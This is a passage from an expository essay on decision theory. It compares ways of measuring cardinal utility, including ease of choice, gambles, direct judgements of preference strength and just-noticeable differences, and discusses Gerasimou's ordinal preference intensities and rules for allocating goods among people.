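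One reply from measurement theory is that lengths depend on a similar convention. We give rods numbers that add up when we lay the rods end to end, but numbers that multiply would record the same facts. Both conventions preserve the number of equal steps. If the friend has enough options, the observer can divide the gap between movie and concert into three equally easy steps, and the gap between museum and hike into two steps of the same size. On the ratio scale each step is a doubling, but the first gap still has three steps and the second has two. The figure of 1.5 compares these counts, so it is not arbitrary, although describing three steps as 1.5 times as much strength as two is a convention.

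The choice of scale matters more when someone averages the numbers. On the original scale, the average utility of the movie and the hike is 5.5, less than the concert's 7. On the other scale, the average is 513, far more than the concert's 128. An observer who expects the friend to rank gambles by their average utility would use the original scale to predict that she prefers the concert to an even chance of the movie or the hike. The other scale would lead the observer to predict the opposite, and the ease ranking cannot show which prediction is right.

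### Utilities from gambles

Choices between gambles also provide a cardinal utility scale. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms, she ranks the gambles by expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Again, the utilities are unique, apart from the choice of zero and unit, only if the theorist represents the preferences by expected utility.

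To place the concert on this scale, the observer sets the hike at 0 and the movie at 1, then looks for a gamble between them that the friend finds exactly as good as the concert. If she needs an 80% chance of the movie, the concert's utility is 0.8. On the ease scale, it is (7 − 1)/(10 − 1), or about 0.67. She may dislike the risk of ending up on the hike, and so demand a better chance of the movie than her strength of preference would justify.

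Alaoui and Penta argue in *What's in a u?* (2025) that strength of preference and attitude to risk are separate even within expected utility theory. A person's attitude to risk depends on how much she values extra money and, independently, on her attitude to "pure risk". Even someone who obeys the theory might therefore have different utilities on the two scales.

Some comparisons of gambles reduce the influence of attitudes to risk. *A Simple Tool for Qualitatively Testing, Quantitatively Measuring, and Normatively Justifying Savage's…* (Köbberling and Wakker, 2004) gives an example with bets on an election. In each row of the table, a person finds the two bets equally good.

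| First bet | Second bet |
|---|---|
| $310 if candidate A wins, otherwise nothing | $200 if A wins, otherwise $100 |
| $520 if candidate A wins, otherwise nothing | $400 if A wins, otherwise $100 |

In both rows, the first bet pays $100 less if A loses. Getting $310 instead of $200 if A wins exactly makes up for this, and so does getting $520 instead of $400. The two improvements therefore seem equally valuable to her. Expected utility theory agrees. If P is the probability that A wins, the rows imply

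P·[u(310) − u(200)] = (1 − P)·[u(100) − u(0)]

P·[u(520) − u(400)] = (1 − P)·[u(100) − u(0)],

so the two utility gaps on the left are equal, whatever P is.

*Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007) used this method to compare utilities from gambles with direct judgements of strength of preference. The study tested 47 economics students in France. The first gamble offered a one-third chance of 5,000 francs and otherwise 2,000 francs. The second offered a one-third chance of a larger amount and otherwise 1,000 francs. Each student found the larger amount that made the two gambles equally good, which averaged 8,048 francs. The researchers then replaced the 5,000 francs with each student's amount and repeated the procedure until they had six steps, which should all be equal in utility.

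The students also judged directly how strong their preferences were. They first looked for an amount they preferred to their 8,048 francs as strongly as they preferred the 8,048 to 5,000, then continued upwards in the same way. The table shows the average amounts in francs, with utility from 0 to 1 on the scale built from gambles.

| Utility | From gambles | From direct judgements |
|---|---|---|
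| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1/6 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2/6 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3/6 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4/6 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5/6 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the differences between the columns is statistically significant. The amounts from direct judgements are all higher, but each judgement built on the one before, so a single early difference could have raised all the later ones. With 47 students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

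The study did detect a large discrepancy. For 34 of the students, Abdellaoui and colleagues also found the certain amount that the student considered as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the student's top amount and a one-third chance of 5,000 francs. The average was 13,329 francs. Under expected utility theory, this amount has a utility of 2/3, but the gambles in the table gave that utility to about 18,000 francs. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory can explain the discrepancy. It holds that people do not weight outcomes by their exact probabilities, and earlier studies suggest that they treat a two-thirds chance much like a 51% chance. After Abdellaoui and colleagues corrected for this, the results of all their methods agreed. The correction does not affect the gambles in the table, because they all use the same probabilities.

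This is encouraging evidence that direct judgements and gambles can reflect the same utility, as long as the researcher separates utility from the way people treat probabilities. But it holds only for averages, because the data for individual students were too noisy. The amounts were also hypothetical, because Abdellaoui and colleagues could not afford to pay the large sums they needed. They needed large sums because utility is almost proportional to money for small ones.

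The experiment did not measure ease, and doing so would not have helped, because everyone finds it easy to choose 8,048 francs over 5,000 and just as easy to choose 11,002 over 8,048. A researcher comparing an ease scale with utilities from gambles would need options such as holidays or meals. People could choose between the options directly, to reveal ease, and then between gambles with those options as prizes.

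### Choice-based cardinalism and the ordinalist answer

Baccelli and Mongin attribute to Suppes a position they call choice-based cardinalism, which departs from ordinalism even further than Lange's position does. Lange and Suppes agree with ordinalists that utility merely represents preferences, but they hold that preferences include comparisons of strength. Lange relied on introspection as evidence of these comparisons, while Suppes thought that choices could reveal them. Evidence can support choice-based cardinalism only if it consists of real choices and the axioms used to derive the utility scale make sense as claims about strength of preference.

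Gambles and choice frequencies meet the first requirement but, in Baccelli and Mongin's view, not the second. Trades between sure things, like those of Suppes and Winet's housewife, meet both. But if she would rather keep both appliances, an experimenter has to force her to accept one of two losses. Baccelli and Mongin reply that experimenters often put people in artificial situations, and that the experimenter could instead offer the reverse trades, which are gains. If one of these is the larger gain, undoing it must be the larger loss. For her answers to be reliable, she should also actually receive the appliance she asks for, which makes the experiment harder to run.

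Ease meets these standards only in part. Baccelli and Mongin think it absurd to apply Suppes and Winet's symmetry axiom to preferences, because it would make someone indifferent between a gain and an equal loss. They note that the axiom suits distances, and it suits ease for the reason given earlier. But this defence works only because the axiom is about ease rather than strength of preference, so the resulting scale needs a further premise to connect it with strength, just as utilities from gambles do. The premise in the ease proposal is that ease depends only on the utility gap, and the experiments with phone plans contradict it.

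Even if the premise were true, an ordinalist could answer that the scale does not help explain ordinary choices. John Hicks wrote in 1939 that demand theory should start from indifference curves alone and that "nothing more can be allowed". If the friend always picks the best outing available, we can predict which one she will choose from her preference order alone.

The answer is correct for someone who never makes mistakes. For anyone else, the scale can help to predict how often she will choose the worse option and how long she will take. The ease ranking alone contains this information only for choices that the observer has ranked. Twenty outings give 190 pairs to choose between. If a difference model holds, the ease of these choices depends on only 18 numbers, since the observer can set two of the twenty utilities freely to fix the zero and unit. An observer who has estimated these numbers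 from some of the choices can predict the ease of the rest. This is a good reason to use the scale even if it doesn't measure strength of preference.

### Gerasimou's alternative

Gerasimou keeps comparisons of strength but gives up the cardinal scale. In his theory, each ordered pair of options has a number s(a,b), which is positive if the person prefers a to b, and s(b,a) = −s(a,b). She prefers a to b more strongly than c to d exactly when s(a,b) is greater than s(c,d). Instead of adding up, the numbers only have to satisfy the condition of lateral consistency mentioned earlier:

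if s(a,b) ≥ 0 and s(b,c) ≥ 0, then s(a,c) ≥ s(a,b) and s(a,c) ≥ s(b,c).

Gerasimou's axioms are much simpler than those for utility differences, requiring neither midpoints nor Scott's endless series of cancellation conditions. For a finite set of options, the ranking of strengths must be complete and transitive, and reversing two swaps must reverse their ranking. If swapping c for a is at least as good as swapping c for b, then a must be at least as good as b. These conditions hold exactly when suitable numbers exist to represent the ranking.

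Gerasimou's theory allows many more rankings of preference gaps than utility differences can represent. Suppose someone has a fixed preference order over four options and no two gaps between them are equal. Sixteen rankings of the gaps satisfy lateral consistency, and utility differences can represent 10 of them. With five options, they can represent only 114 of 768. Gerasimou concludes that cardinal utility rules out perfectly reasonable preferences. But a theory that rules out more is easier to test, and the observer who predicted the ease of unseen choices relied on gaps adding up.

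Gerasimou supports his earlier objection that cardinal utility is unrealistically precise with an argument by Kaushik Basu. Basu argues that cardinal utility would let people compare even differences between differences in strength of preference, and so on without limit. This objection seems weaker, because a person only has to say which of two choices is easier, and the observer derives the ratios from many such answers. The assumption that strengths add up does need defending.

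Comparison complexity is a problem for the ease proposal even without additivity. In the earlier phone plan example, the customer should prefer plan B to plan A and plan A to plan C. If ease measures strength of preference, then lateral consistency, Gerasimou's weaker condition, requires the choice between B and C to be at least as easy as the choice between A and C. The condition fails because the choice between B and C is harder.

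### Comparing different people

An ease ranking also doesn't determine how one person's utilities compare with another's. Suppose the friend and her flatmate both want the last cinema ticket, and whoever doesn't get it will go to the concert. The gap between movie and concert is 3 on her scale and 2 on his. Multiplying all his utilities by ten makes his gap 20 but leaves his preference order and ease ranking unchanged, so the scales cannot show who would lose more by going to the concert.

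In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a common unit, the *just-noticeable difference*, which is the smallest difference that someone can reliably detect. Psychologists often define it as the difference that people judge correctly 75% of the time. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, apply it to preferences. In their model, person i prefers x to y only if

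uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) > δᵢ,

where δᵢ is that person's just-noticeable difference in utility. The model allows for small differences that nobody can detect. Someone may be unable to tell her coffee from the same coffee with one more grain of sugar, however many grains it already contains, and still dislike very sweet coffee.

Argenziano and Gilboa show how this unit can lead to a rule for choosing between distributions of goods. They assume that society also has preferences and a threshold, δ₀. Their main axiom, *Consistency*, applies when two distributions differ only in what one person gets. Society must then prefer one distribution exactly when that person does. With some technical assumptions, this implies that society ranks distributions by

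Σ (δ₀/δᵢ)·uᵢ,

at least when each person's utilities differ by whole numbers of just-noticeable differences. A person's weight is therefore inversely proportional to her threshold. The reason is that an improvement must reach the same threshold for society to notice it, whoever benefits. An improvement of one just-noticeable difference therefore has to count equally for everyone.

If the friend's just-noticeable difference is 1.5 and her flatmate's is 0.5, the movie is better than the concert by two just-noticeable differences for her and four for him, so he should get the ticket. Argenziano and Gilboa argue that similar calculations support common moral views. A disabled driver is more likely than others to notice every extra 100 metres between the parking space and the entrance, and an extra dollar makes a more noticeable difference to someone who is starving than to someone who spends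 $500 a day.

The Consistency axiom also avoids a problem with Yew-Kwang Ng's earlier derivation (1975). Ng's axiom implies that it is an improvement to take a cent from someone who doesn't notice the loss and give it to someone who notices the gain. Consistency does not imply this, because it applies only to changes in a single person's goods.

Nevertheless, the rule gives more weight to people who can make finer distinctions. Argenziano and Gilboa consider two people dividing two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. A connoisseur notices many differences between the wines and the other person notices few, so the rule gives the connoisseur the better bottle. This seems unfair, especially if she developed her taste because she could afford good wine.

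Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the other person could learn too. In a two-period model, drinking good wine in the first period makes him more sensitive to its quality in the second. Society may then do best to give him some of the good wine in the first period, even though the connoisseur would be more sensitive to its quality. This answers the objection only if he can learn and the later benefits are large enough. If the other person never develops a finer taste, the connoisseur still gets the better wine.

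Measuring just-noticeable differences by choice frequencies creates a related problem, because their size depends on how noisy a person's choices are. Under softmax with no initial bias, someone chooses the better option 75% of the time when the utility gap is ln 3, or about 1.1, times her noise level. More time to think usually reduces the noise. In the simulated snack choices described earlier, the noise level was 1.18 with four seconds to choose and 0.69 with twelve, so the extra eight seconds would increase a person's weight by about 70% even though her utilities stay the same. Higher stakes, however, may not increase the number of just-noticeable differences. When Duffy and Smith doubled the payment for choosing a longer line, people's accuracy did not improve.

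Gerasimou (2026), in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, compares people without using a common unit of utility. He ranks all the possible improvements for each person from largest to smallest. If an improvement ranks higher for one person than for another, he counts it as mattering more to the first. His example is three football fans who value tickets for three matches differently.

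| Match | First fan | Second fan | Third fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,000 | $100 | $20 |
| B | $1,500 | $40 | $30 |
| C | $800 | $20 | $50 |

The third fan should get match C, but the other two prefer A to B. Maximising the total dollar value would give A to the first fan, because getting A instead of B is worth $500 to him and only $60 to the second fan. Gerasimou gives A to the second fan, because for her the improvement from B to A is larger than the improvement from C to B, while for the first fan it is smaller. The first fan therefore has no advantage from being willing to pay more for every ticket.

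This method needs only a ranking of how strong preferences are, so a ranking of choices by ease could supply the data if ease tracked strength. But it treats someone who barely cares which match she sees the same as someone who cares enormously, if their rankings are the same. Gerasimou defends this equal treatment by arguing that the rankings contain all the available information about how much people care. With four or more people, his comparisons can also form a cycle, in which every acceptable allocation loses to another. His proposed procedure for allocating goods also sometimes lets people gain by misreporting how strong their preferences are.
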